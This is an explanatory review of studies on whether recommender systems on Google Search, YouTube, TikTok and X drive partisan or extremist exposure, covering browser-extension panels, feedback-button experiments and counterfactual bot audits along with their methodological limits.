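Suppose a man likes posts about football and cooking equally and clicks on half of whatever he sees. By chance, his feed starts with six football posts and four cooking posts. He clicks on three football posts and two cooking posts, so 60% of his clicks are on football. Each time the feed updates, the recommender favours the leading topic by setting the ratio of posts to the square of the ratio of clicks. Football's share of the feed rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. His click history now looks like that of someone who much prefers football, although his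 tastes haven't changed.

An extension that recorded the ignored posts would reveal this, because he still clicks on half the posts about each topic. But its record would not show the feed's effect if months of football posts had made him a fan. His click rate would then correctly measure his present taste, which the feed had partly produced. Researchers who compared him only with people equally keen on football would miss the effect they were looking for. Zielnicki and colleagues note that economists have a related difficulty in explaining repeated purchases. People may buy something again because they bought it before, or because they liked it all along.

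The strength of this feedback on real platforms is uncertain. The simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) made users' behaviour more alike without giving them better recommendations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) warns that such simulations rely on assumptions that may not hold outside them, and that experiments on real users tend to be short. Unlike in the 2017 simulations, the improved recommender in the 2025 Netflix experiment spread viewing out, shifting it from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, and the index of concentration fell by 1.2%. That experiment lasted 60 days, and earlier versions of the recommender may have influenced every subscriber's tastes before it began. Experiments that change a feed for a few weeks likewise leave the effects of years of earlier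 exposure in place.

### Following the same people over time

Researchers who can't change the ranking can at least avoid comparing different people. They survey the same group several times, record its browsing between surveys, and compare each person with herself. If Yᵢₜ is person i's outcome in survey t and Xᵢₜ is her use of a platform just before it, a simple model is

Yᵢₜ = uᵢ + b × Xᵢₜ + error

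where uᵢ stands for everything about her that stays the same, such as her schooling. Subtracting her own average from each side removes uᵢ, even if nobody has measured it.

Suppose a woman spends 10 minutes a day on Facebook before the first survey and 20 before the second, and scores 0.80 and then 0.79 on a test of telling true claims from false ones. A man spends 60 and then 70 minutes, and scores 0.70 and then 0.69. Comparing the two people suggests that each extra minute lowers the score by 0.002 points (a gap of 0.10 over 50 minutes). Comparing each person's two surveys gives 0.001 (0.01 over 10 minutes), so half of the apparent effect came from stable differences between the two people.

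*Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) used this approach with surveys from the 2012 and 2016 campaigns. In 2012, social media use had a small effect on false beliefs about Barack Obama, mainly among strong partisans, and none on beliefs about his Republican opponent. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) added tracking data to surveys of two panels. The first panel answered five surveys around the 2020 US election, and the second answered seven monthly surveys about the COVID-19 pandemic. YouGov supplied records of app and web use for 624 people in the first panel and 1,010 in the second.

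In each survey, the researchers asked participants to judge true and false claims from news stories that had recently spread widely on social media. The average score was about 0.75 in both panels, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Tracked use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram had no statistically significant relation to the score, whether the researchers counted minutes, visits or hours of the day with a visit. People who reported using YouTube more did slightly better in both panels, and in the pandemic panel so did people who reported using Twitter more.

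Li and colleagues suspect that the positive results come from errors in self-reporting. The tracking data may also be inaccurate, since they didn't cover every device. If someone moves from a tracked laptop to an untracked phone between two surveys, her recorded use falls while her actual use stays the same. Such errors make a real effect look smaller, especially when researchers rely only on changes within a person.

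Comparing people with themselves also can't remove influences that change over time. In the last week of a campaign, a person may spend longer on Twitter and also watch more television news, which could improve her score and hide a harmful effect of Twitter. Someone who has just heard a puzzling rumour may go online to check it, so that the confusion led to the browsing. If years of earlier exposure have made a person more gullible, that is part of uᵢ, so the method removes it along with the effect of the person's schooling.

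The study gives good reason to doubt that an extra hour on these platforms made most Americans much worse at recognising false claims in 2020 and 2021. It is much weaker evidence about algorithms, because it examined the time people spent on the platforms and nobody varied the ranking. Ten more minutes on Facebook could expose one user to a false rumour and another to its correction, so the average effect of those minutes could be close to zero even if the ranking affected both users.

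## Comparing what users were shown with what they chose

Li and colleagues knew how long people had spent on each platform, but not what the platforms had shown them. A browser extension that saves pages records both the items shown and the ones a person chose, so researchers can compare the two without changing the ranking.

Suppose a strong Democrat and a strong Republican both search Google for "border wall" and get the same ten links. She opens the New York Times, which scores −0.260 on the scale that reflects which party's supporters share a site, and he opens Fox News, at 0.608. What they read differs by 0.868 points and what they saw doesn't differ at all, so the results page can't explain why they read different things. More generally:

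gap in what people opened = gap in what they saw + gap their choices added

If the gap between partisans is small in what they saw but large in what they opened, the argument goes, then the difference comes mostly from their choices, not the recommender.

This argument is only about differences between groups. If Google dropped Fox News from everyone's results, the gap in exposure would still be zero, even though the Republican would lose the link he wanted. Because the comparison includes no alternative ranking, it can show whether a recommender treats partisans differently, but not how much it shapes what all of them see.

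In 2015, Bakshy and colleagues concluded from Facebook's logs that people's own choices did more than the ranking to limit how much they saw from the other political side. In its coverage of the Google study, which outside researchers carried out with volunteers' data, Quartz pointed out that Bakshy and colleagues worked for Facebook.

### The Google Search study

Robertson and colleagues made this comparison during the 2018 and 2020 American election campaigns. In 2018 they recruited from a YouGov survey that oversampled strong partisans, and 11.5% of its 3,106 respondents installed the extension and supplied data. In 2020 they recruited from a much larger survey, and only 0.4% of its 189,711 respondents installed the extension and supplied data. The extension saved results pages and collected evidence of which results people followed. For that evidence, it used Google account histories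 in 2018 and a log of the active tab in 2020, because Google had changed its history service in between. The researchers measured overall engagement from the browser's own history.

The partisan gap is the average score of strong Republicans' news sites minus that of strong Democrats'.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results pages saved | 105,327 from 276 people | 227,659 from 459 people |
| Follows from those results | 279,680 from 262 people | 212,796 from 459 people |
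| Visits of any kind | 14.7 million from 333 people | 31.2 million from 688 people |
| Partisan gap in exposure | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Partisan gap in follows | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Partisan gap in overall engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in exposure is slightly larger than the distance between the Washington Post and the New York Times (0.026), while the gap in overall engagement equals the distance between Fox News and Breitbart.

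These figures come from the preprint. The version *Nature* published in May 2023 may show slightly different gaps because its samples differ. *New research pushes back against charge* (Stening, 2023), an article from the university where several of the researchers work, gives 418 participants for the 2020 results pages, compared with 459 in the preprint.

After controlling for age, other personal characteristics and the wording of people's searches, the researchers found no consistent relationship between partisan identity and the results people saw. Strong Republicans still followed links to sites further to the right than independents did, by 0.09 points in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. The sites strong Democrats visited from the results didn't differ significantly in political slant from those independents visited in either year, so the evidence that people choose search results that match their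 politics comes only from strong Republicans.

Without the controls, the results pages already contained 0.062 of the 0.106-point gap in follows in 2018, or 58%, and 39% of the gap in 2020. These shares are approximate because the study gave more weight to higher-ranked results when scoring exposure but used a plain average for follows. Choice therefore accounts for most of the gap in both years only if the wording of a search also counts as a choice.

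The finding for unreliable news depends on what each percentage is a share of. For the average participant in 2020, unreliable sites supplied 0.72% of the news links in search results, 2.03% of the news links followed and 1.86% of all news visits. The preprint's main text describes the 0.72% as a share of results pages, but its supplementary table lists it as a share of news links and gives 1.18% as the share of pages with at least one unreliable link.

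In 2020, unreliable news made up 0.04% of all search results and 0.04% of all the pages people visited. News of any kind made up about 15% of search results but only 3% of visits, so unreliable sites were a larger share of the news people visited than of the news in their results. In 2018, unreliable news was about twice as common among all visits (0.23%) as among all search results (0.12%).

### What the comparison treats as choice

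Overall engagement includes every page a person opened, however they reached it. A Republican who opens a Breitbart article from his Facebook feed has picked it from a list that Facebook's recommender compiled, yet the study counts the visit as his choice. The largest partisan gaps are in this measure, which is good evidence that Google's results weren't the main source of the difference in what partisans read, but much weaker evidence that algorithms in general weren't. Robertson and colleagues call for research on the wider set of sources that people use, online and offline.

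Search terms raise a similar problem. Suppose a woman watches a week of recommended videos about "ballot harvesting" and then searches for that phrase. Google returns sites that use it, and these probably lean further right than sites about "postal voting". Controlling for the wording attributes this difference to her rather than to Google, although she got the phrase from the videos. This is the right way to test whether Google gives partisans different results for the same search, but it doesn't show that recommenders had no effect on what she saw.

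Other evidence supports the narrower conclusion about Google. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, told Stening that the team had been looking for strong partisan personalisation in Google's results since 2013 and had never found it. Browsing studies reviewed in *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024) also link search engine use to more varied news sources.

The site scores could hide differences in both exposure and choice. Only 22% of the 11,902 sites that the researchers classed as news had a partisanship score. Robertson and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't detect differences within a site. If Google showed Democrats one set of New York Times articles and Republicans another, the measured gap would be zero. The measures of follows and visits have the same weakness, so it doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

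Averages can also hide a small group with unusual results. About 13% of the 2020 volunteers were strong Republicans, which would be roughly 60 of the 459 people with saved results. If three of them saw results 0.4 points further to the right than the other 57, the group's average would rise by only 0.02. That is too little to stand out in a sample of this size, but those three people would be in something like a filter bubble.

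In 2020, 25.1% of participants accounted for 90% of exposures to unreliable news, and 7.2% accounted for 90% of follows. The researchers take this as further evidence that a few people seek out unreliable news. But part of the difference arises because follows were much rarer than exposures. The extension recorded 5,184 unreliable links in search results but only 195 follows to unreliable sites, and 195 events can't be spread as widely across 459 people as 5,184 can.

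### Extremist videos on YouTube in 2020

On YouTube, the suggestions beside a video depend partly on what the person is watching. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, studied these suggestions with 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. A browser extension logged every page the participants visited and saved the HTML whenever they opened a YouTube video. The researchers extracted the suggestions, usually 20 per video, from the saved pages and checked the subscribe button to see whether the viewer already subscribed to the channel. They estimated viewing time as the time until the participant visited the next page, capped at the video's length.

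The researchers classed 290 channels as extremist, such as those of white supremacists, using lists compiled by other researchers, journalists and campaign groups. They classed another 322 as "alternative", meaning that these channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for 22% of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

During the study, only 15% of participants opened a video from an alternative channel and 6% opened one from an extremist channel. 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6%, about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels and 85% of views of extremist ones. About half of the views of videos from these channels came straight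 after a page outside YouTube, compared with about 41% for other videos.

To test the idea that YouTube leads people down "rabbit holes", the researchers counted visits that met increasingly strict conditions.

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video was from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
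| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommender played a secondary role in 2020. Unlike the Google study, theirs can't base that conclusion on people having been shown similar things, because the suggestions varied with the video being watched. Beside alternative videos, 50.3% of suggestions led to alternative or extremist channels, but such suggestions were very rare beside mainstream news and other videos. Alternative and extremist channels also accounted for 53.7% of the recommendations people followed from alternative videos, close to their share of the suggestions. Choice made a large difference only beside extremist videos, where the two kinds of channel accounted for 54.3% of suggestions and 73.8% of the recommendations followed.

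The conclusion instead depends on the order of events: people had subscribed, or were already watching such videos, before YouTube suggested more.

### How people came to subscribe

The study can establish that order only from July 2020. If a man clicked on a recommended video in 2018, liked it and subscribed to the channel, the extension would record him as a subscriber two years later. The last two conditions in the table would then exclude every recommendation he followed to that channel. Those two conditions reduce the rabbit-hole share of visits from 0.07% to 0.01%, so the result depends heavily on assuming that viewers subscribed on their own initiative.

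Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. YouTube announced changes in 2019 to reduce recommendations of such content, and the people most susceptible to it may have found it before then. Viewers of these channels had tended to score high on hostile sexism in a survey at the end of 2018, but the researchers note that earlier recommendations could have contributed to those attitudes too, so they make no causal claim. Their saved pages could answer part of the question, because they would show whether a button changed from "Subscribe" to "Subscribed" during the study, soon after someone followed a recommendation.

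A visit from outside YouTube may not be a free choice either. Another recommender may have selected the link for the person's Facebook or Twitter feed. The extension also recorded only the previous page, not the link. A person who read her email and then opened a bookmarked video would appear to have followed a link from the email.

A further complication, raised in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), is that reading a news site may influence what YouTube suggests later. Google's privacy policy allows the company to use people's activity on other sites that carry its services to personalise recommendations.

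The people whose viewing mattered most were also the hardest to recruit. YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people, and 778 (39%) installed the extension. Only 97 people installed it from another group of 1,000, who were chosen because they had expressed high levels of racial or gender resentment. Weighting can give those 97 the right share of the population, but it can't show whether the other 903 reached extremist videos in the same way. Chen and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound, and even a small share of YouTube's users is a large number of people.

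### Mozilla's test of YouTube's feedback buttons

If users could easily stop YouTube from suggesting something, unwelcome suggestions that kept appearing would partly reflect their decision not to object. Mozilla tested whether users had this control through its browser extension RegretsReporter, which it had first released to collect complaints. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets*, 37,380 people installed the first version, and 1,662 of them reported 3,362 videos they regretted watching between July 2020 and May 2021.

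Hackett (2021) reported in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds* that YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos volunteers regretted. That figure reveals little on its own, since YouTube has attributed 70% of watch time to its recommendations. Volunteers were also 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. This comparison is more useful, but people who search for a video usually have a reason to want it, so the difference doesn't show that YouTube recommends badly.

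The second version was an experiment that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and suggestions and randomly assigned volunteers to six groups. For four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the site's own signals, such as a dislike. For the fifth, the placebo group, it did nothing, and the sixth group saw no button. People in the placebo group also used the button to reject videos, so their later suggestions show what would have happened if YouTube had received no signal.

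Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. The researchers paired each rejected video with the suggestions that followed it. Research assistants judged whether the videos in 44,434 of these pairs were similar, and a model estimated similarity for the rest of the 163 million. Mozilla called a similar suggestion a "bad recommendation". Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented:

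| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

In the placebo group, about 2.3% of later suggestions resembled a rejected video, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. If the percentages in the table applied to all suggestions, the strongest signal would reduce these unwanted suggestions from 23 in every 1,000 to 13, and the weakest to about 20. These figures are rough because the percentages come only from pairs the assistants judged, most of which Mozilla did not choose at random.

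Mozilla concludes that the controls are inadequate. But similarity to a rejected video is an imperfect measure of what people don't want. One of Mozilla's examples pairs a Fox News video about Justin Trudeau with another by the same presenter about transgender people, and a viewer might well reject the first but welcome the second. Mozilla concedes it isn't clear whether rejecting one video should suppress a whole topic.

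The result for "Don't recommend channel" is less ambiguous. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later suggestions in the placebo group and 0.1% in the group that sent this signal, so YouTube still suggested the channel about a quarter as often as it otherwise would have. Some people who sent the signal may have gone back to the channel through a search, which could have overridden the signal.

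Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts and found that "Not interested", the weakest signal in Mozilla's study, removed 88% of homepage suggestions on a topic. The results may differ largely because the accounts rejected suggestions repeatedly and watched nothing in between, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube. Liu and colleagues object that the volunteers could also press YouTube's own buttons or watch more videos like those they had rejected. Randomisation should have made such habits about equally common in every group, but if people in the placebo group also used YouTube's buttons, Mozilla's experiment would understate how well the signals work.

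Both studies found that feedback affected the homepage more than the suggestions beside a video, which are the kind Chen and colleagues collected. In a survey of 300 American adults, Liu and colleagues found that 44% didn't know about the "Not interested" button. So users can steer YouTube to some extent, but if a suggestion keeps appearing, that is weak evidence that they want it.

### Search results since AI Overviews

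Robertson and colleagues collected their data several years before Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024. Back then, people who wanted more than a short extract usually had to open a link, so follows were a reasonable record of what they took from a search. Now people can read an answer and leave without following a link. *SearchLog* (2026), which presents an extension for laboratory studies, makes the same point about logs of searches, clicks and addresses. The extension also saves the text of the summary.

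In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed 68,879 searches made in March 2025 by 900 American members of an online panel run by the polling company Ipsos. About 18% produced an AI Overview. On pages with an Overview, people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the Overview in only 1%. On pages without one, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for features of the search such as its length. However, they collected the results pages in April, so these may differ from the pages people saw.

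An experiment gives firmer evidence that the summaries cause the drop. In January and February 2026, Agarwal and Sen used an extension to hide AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group of Americans (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. For these, people made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search when they could see the Overview and 0.61 when they couldn't.

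These studies measured how often people click, so they don't update the partisan gaps from 2018 and 2020. But fewer clicks could change such a gap even if partisans read much the same things as before. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each used to open 60 news results a month, with a gap of 0.10 between their averages. In 20 of those searches they opened the same mainstream sites, but now they both read the summary instead. Their choices differed only in the other 40 clicks, so the measured gap rises to 0.15, and a researcher could easily conclude that their choices had become more partisan.

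Measures of what users were shown also need to separate the parts of a results page, because a single average over all the links could hide a partisan gap in one part. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery submitted 55,393 trending searches to Google in March and April 2026. Nearly 30% of the sites that the Overviews cited did not appear in the first page of ordinary results, which suggests that Google selects them by a different process. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025) distinguishes the ordinary results from a news block that Google added a few months before the 2024 election and that may follow different rules.

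## Replaying real viewing histories with automated accounts

Chen and colleagues could see which videos YouTube suggested and which ones people opened, but not what the same people would have watched if they had let YouTube choose for them. A script can make an automated account follow YouTube's choices by clicking on the first suggestion every time. The difficulty is giving the account a realistic viewing history, since YouTube bases its suggestions partly on what an account has already watched.

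Commercial panels record real viewing histories, including those of the few people who watch a lot of extremist video and would probably never install a university's browser extension. But panels don't record the recommendations people ignored, so they can't show whether a member who watches more far-right videos each month was recommended more of them or chose more of them from the same mix.

### Accounts that follow a script

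In *Scaling up search engine audits*, Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2022) started every scripted account's search at the same minute and cleared the browser after each search, so that neither timing nor leftover cookies could explain a difference between accounts.

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts. Each account watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded YouTube's homepage and followed the "up next" video at the top of the sidebar for up to 20 steps. The first homepage video matched the account's category 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts and 58.0% of the time for very-left accounts.

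Following the recommendations led to only slightly more extreme videos. On a scale from −1 to 1, the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched moved from 0.77 to 0.79. The team's 2022 preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, described a similar shift, from 0.78 to 0.83, as radicalisation. The published paper calls the change too small to matter much.

Channels that other researchers had listed as problematic, such as those promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory, never supplied more than 2.5% of the up-next recommendations, yet 36.1% of the accounts encountered at least one. Both figures can be true because each account followed a long series of recommendations. For example, an account with a 2% chance of encountering such a channel at each of 20 steps has a 33% chance of encountering at least one.

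Another team used real people instead of automated accounts. According to Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, 527 YouTube users installed a browser extension in the autumn of 2020 and clicked through 20 suggested videos, always choosing the one at the same position in the list, such as the third. The suggestions therefore reflected their real viewing histories. By the end, liberals and conservatives were getting slightly different suggestions, and everyone's had moved a little to the right. Fourteen people, about 3%, reached suggestions that were both extreme and narrow.

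Both studies show where YouTube's suggestions lead someone who always accepts them, but not whether the same person would have watched something more extreme by choosing freely.

### How the replay works

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined a panel's real histories with scripted accounts:

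1. They took the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from a panel run by the market research company Nielsen, covering October 2021 to December 2022. From the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they drew 24,871 histories of 120 consecutive videos.
2. They sorted the histories by the politics of the first 60 videos, ignoring the rest so that later viewing couldn't influence the selection. They then picked 125 histories, 32 centrist and 93 far-right.
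3. For each history, four automated accounts, logged in to Google, watched the first 60 videos in the same order. This gave YouTube the same evidence about all four.
4. One account continued with the real person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a rule for 60 videos: play the up-next video, play a random one of the top 30 in the sidebar, or play a random one of the top 15 on the homepage.
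5. The researchers gave every video the partisan score of its channel and compared the averages for the last 60 videos.

Far-right histories made up only about 1% of those that included any news, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two. Researchers can deliberately include more of them, a major advantage of the design, because automated accounts don't need the consent of the people whose viewing they copy. The accounts watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and shortened the person's pauses between videos.

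YouTube's suggestions vary by chance even between identical accounts, so the team repeated the experiment an average of between two and three times per history, for a total of 1,304 runs. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) also uses identical accounts, cloning them after a single initial run to test TikTok's feed controls.

The central calculation is a subtraction:

estimated preference = average score of the real history − average score under the rule

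Suppose a man's first 60 videos include many from far-right channels. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every far-right video score 0.20 and every other video 0. The four accounts might then watch the following in the second half:

| Account | Far-right videos out of 60 | Average score | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the real history | 30 | 0.10 | |
| Up next | 15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
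| Random from sidebar | 18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Random from homepage | 9 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

All three estimates are positive, so the man watched more partisan videos than YouTube would have played him under any of the rules. If the up-next account had watched 45 far-right videos, its average would have been 0.15 and the estimate −0.05, meaning that the recommendations would have led further right than the man's own choices did.

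### What the replay found

The estimates were 0.029 for the up-next rule, 0.016 for the random sidebar rule and 0.047 for the random homepage rule. The homepage was the most moderate source of videos. These differences are modest, since video scores in the study had a standard deviation of 0.08 and the researchers classed channels scoring above 0.16 as far-right.

For centrist viewers, the real and rule-following accounts watched much the same mixture of videos. The gap widened with the number of far-right videos among the first 60. Each additional one raised the estimated gap by 0.002 or 0.003, depending on the rule, so 20 more would raise it by 0.04 to 0.06.

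The three headline figures need careful interpretation because they are the constant terms of a regression that also includes the number of centrist, right and far-right videos in the first half. Unless the researchers centred those counts on their averages, each figure describes someone who had watched none of these videos, and few people fit that description. The finding for heavy partisan viewers doesn't depend on this, because a direct comparison of the accounts also shows the gap for them.

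The experiment also examined why people who watch two to four far-right videos in quick succession tend to watch more of them afterwards. Panel research had found this pattern but couldn't show whether the person or the recommender was responsible. When the accounts switched to a rule after such a burst, they mostly watched less partisan videos than the person did. The exception was the up-next rule after a burst of two videos, where the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

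The result held in several further tests. A separate experiment with mainly far-left viewers gave a similar pattern, as did one in which accounts copied the 17 most far-right histories and also subscribed to each person's three most visited channels.

### How quickly YouTube forgets

A second experiment tested how suggestions change when somebody's viewing changes. Each account copied one of 44 far-right histories for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to the history of a randomly chosen centrist. The researchers measured how long the suggestions took after the switch to look like a centrist's, which they called the *forgetting time*.

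After the switch, sidebar suggestions took about 30 videos to become neutral on average, and far-right suggestions disappeared between the 30th and 40th, whether the account had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a small share of its suggestions were still far-right 90 videos after the switch. The homepage changed more slowly for accounts with a longer far-right history.

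The sidebar may adjust quickly partly because it depends so much on the video currently playing. An account that plays only centrist videos would get centrist suggestions beside them even if YouTube still used the account's full viewing history. The homepage has no current video, so it is a better test of whether older viewing still affects recommendations.

Someone who watches five videos a day would get through thirty in less than a week. But the accounts switched completely, and people who lose interest in a subject rarely do. Someone who still opens one far-right video in ten might keep receiving such suggestions for much longer, which the experiment didn't test.

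### What the subtraction leaves out

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that YouTube's recommender has, if anything, a moderating influence. They treat a person's real viewing history as a record of what that person wanted. But people choose many of their videos from YouTube's suggestions, so the history reflects both their preferences and the recommender.

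Suppose that the man in the table would have watched 10 far-right videos out of 60 without suggestions. With suggestions he watches 30, because most sidebars contain a few far-right videos and he picks those. The up-next account, which does not select by his tastes, watches 15. The estimated preference is still 0.05, although the recommender has tripled his far-right viewing.

Testing whether the recommender reduced a person's partisan viewing would require comparing what they watched with suggestions to what they would have watched without them. An automated account can't reproduce their viewing without suggestions, because nobody knows what they would have looked for. The replay instead compares a person's choices from suggestions with suggestions that nobody chose from, so it can't show a reduction.

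The up-next rule matches what happens when a viewer leaves autoplay on and YouTube plays its top suggestion after each video. For such viewers, the study is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not, on average, lead to more partisan videos than people were already choosing.

Experiments that let people choose what to watch don't need an artificial rule for picking the next video. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), participants picked their next video from four. Some were offered mostly videos from the same political side as the last one, and others an even split between the two sides. The sessions lasted at most five videos, so the limited effects are weak evidence about months of viewing.

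The subtraction also credits to the man any tastes that years of earlier recommendations helped to form.

Averages could also hide effects on the people critics worry about most. The Brookings figure of 14 in 527 suggests that extreme paths exist but are rare. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had only 17 histories in their most far-right group. If the recommender pulled 5% of such viewers toward more extreme videos, there would be a 42% chance that a sample of 17 included none of them. Repeating each run reduces the effect of randomness in YouTube's recommendations, but it doesn't add new kinds of viewer.

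The last problem is timing. The histories date from 2021 and 2022, but the accounts replayed them in early 2023, after the American midterm elections. If YouTube had fewer new partisan videos by then, its suggestions would look more moderate than histories recorded during the campaign. The accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The researchers doubt that this changed YouTube's response but couldn't rule it out. Because the replay came after YouTube's 2019 changes to its recommender, the study can't test claims about earlier years.

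### Why scripted accounts gave a different answer

Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube favours videos that match a viewer's politics, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that its recommendations have a moderating effect. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compare the recommendations with. In Haroon and colleagues' scripted audit, a history one point further right went with a first homepage recommendation only 0.58 points further right. At that rate, if a centrist account's first recommendation scored 0, an account whose training videos averaged 0.80 would get one scoring about 0.46. That is 0.46 points more partisan than the centrist's recommendation, the comparison Haroon and colleagues emphasise, and 0.34 points less partisan than the account's own history, the comparison Hosseinmardi and colleagues emphasise in their replay.

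The scripted accounts also had more uniform viewing histories than most people do, since every training video came from one category. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that such audits assume more extreme viewing than any real user's.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by a team that included two of the replay study's researchers, offers a further explanation. Its simulated recommender suggested items that similar users had consumed. When a new user started with a far-right item and picked suggestions at random, the far-right share of the suggestions rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users picked according to their tastes, they consumed less extreme content on average than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue. The extreme items were niche, so most users passed them over. The same could happen with any niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry,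 the paper's example.

The simulation shows that blind clicking can produce a drift that real users would not follow. It modeled 600 users and 600 items with only one set of parameters, so it doesn't show that YouTube works this way.

Scripted audits also disagree with each other. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a lean to the right, whereas *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, which used 360 accounts with their own Google logins, found a lean to the left. Haroon and colleagues scored each video by the politics of the people who tweeted it, the Brookings team inferred a video's politics from the Reddit communities that shared it, and the replay study scored whole channels. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand argue that valid conclusions from such audits depend on many separate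 choices of this kind.

### Newer audits of TikTok and X

More recent audits have moved to other platforms, but most still give accounts an invented viewing history. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 week-long tests with new accounts between April and November 2024 for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Partisan accounts first watched up to 400 videos from one party's supporters, then up to 1,200 from the For You feed. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that matched their side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. Political videos surged after the first stage and then became less common, but they stayed more common than in the feeds of accounts that had skipped that stage.

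This is good evidence that TikTok treated the two sets of accounts differently, but weaker evidence about why. Eight of the 12 channels that trained the Democratic accounts belonged to office holders, while the Republican set leaned towards independent creators, so TikTok may have responded to the type of channel. The researchers could also classify only the videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of the recommendations.

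*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* replaced the script with a language model. Each of 1,120 accounts on X had one of 14 personas, built from census data and political surveys, and the model decided whether that persona would like a post, read the replies, follow the author or move on. Accounts with the same persona differed only in the age, gender or location they showed to X, so the researchers could attribute differences in their feeds to those details. Averaged across all personas, the details made almost no difference, but they changed the feeds of particular personas in different directions.

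Unlike a fixed rule, a persona reacts to what it sees, but nobody has checked its choices against those of a particular person. Donated TikTok archives could supply real viewing histories to replay on the platform.

### Browsing on other sites

The automated accounts watched the person's YouTube videos but didn't visit the other sites that person had read. Google may use those visits too, and Google Analytics alone runs on about 45% of websites. In March 2026, *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* presented the first results of a test of this possibility.

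Each automated browser started with an empty profile and watched one sports video, because YouTube's homepage offers no suggestions before that. It saved the homepage, opened 20 news articles for up to a minute each, and saved the homepage again. It repeated the reading and the second save daily for five days. Four groups read articles from extreme-left, left, right or extreme-right outlets. A fifth read articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had tagged as misinformation, and a control group read no articles. The researchers ran the test in Chrome, which allowed Google's trackers, and in Brave, which blocks them. None of the browsers was signed in to Google.

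The 100 accounts collected 23,854 suggested videos before the reading and 27,162 afterwards. A language model scored how close each video's title and transcript were in meaning to false claims listed by PolitiFact, using cosine similarity, on which 1 is the closest match. After the reading, similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome but did not rise in Brave.

The difference between the browsers suggests that tracking influences what YouTube recommends. It is weak evidence that tracking spreads misinformation, because a video debunking a claim resembles the claim about as closely as a video repeating it. Similarity to fact-checked claims would also rise if the homepage moved from sport towards news, since fact-checkers mostly examine political claims. The researchers have not yet measured whether the reading shifted the political slant of the suggestions, or tested signed-in accounts like the replayed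 ones.

Nielsen's panel recorded visits to other sites as well as to YouTube. A later replay could therefore have one account repeat all of a person's browsing and another repeat only the YouTube visits. Any consistent difference between the suggestions the two accounts receive would measure the effect of the other sites.

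## Experiments that change the page inside the browser

Automated accounts can show what YouTube would have played for somebody, but not how that person would have reacted. A browser extension lets researchers test the reaction without the platform's cooperation or knowledge, because it can alter a page before the volunteer sees it. If the extension alters pages for a randomly chosen group, researchers can also tell what the alteration caused.

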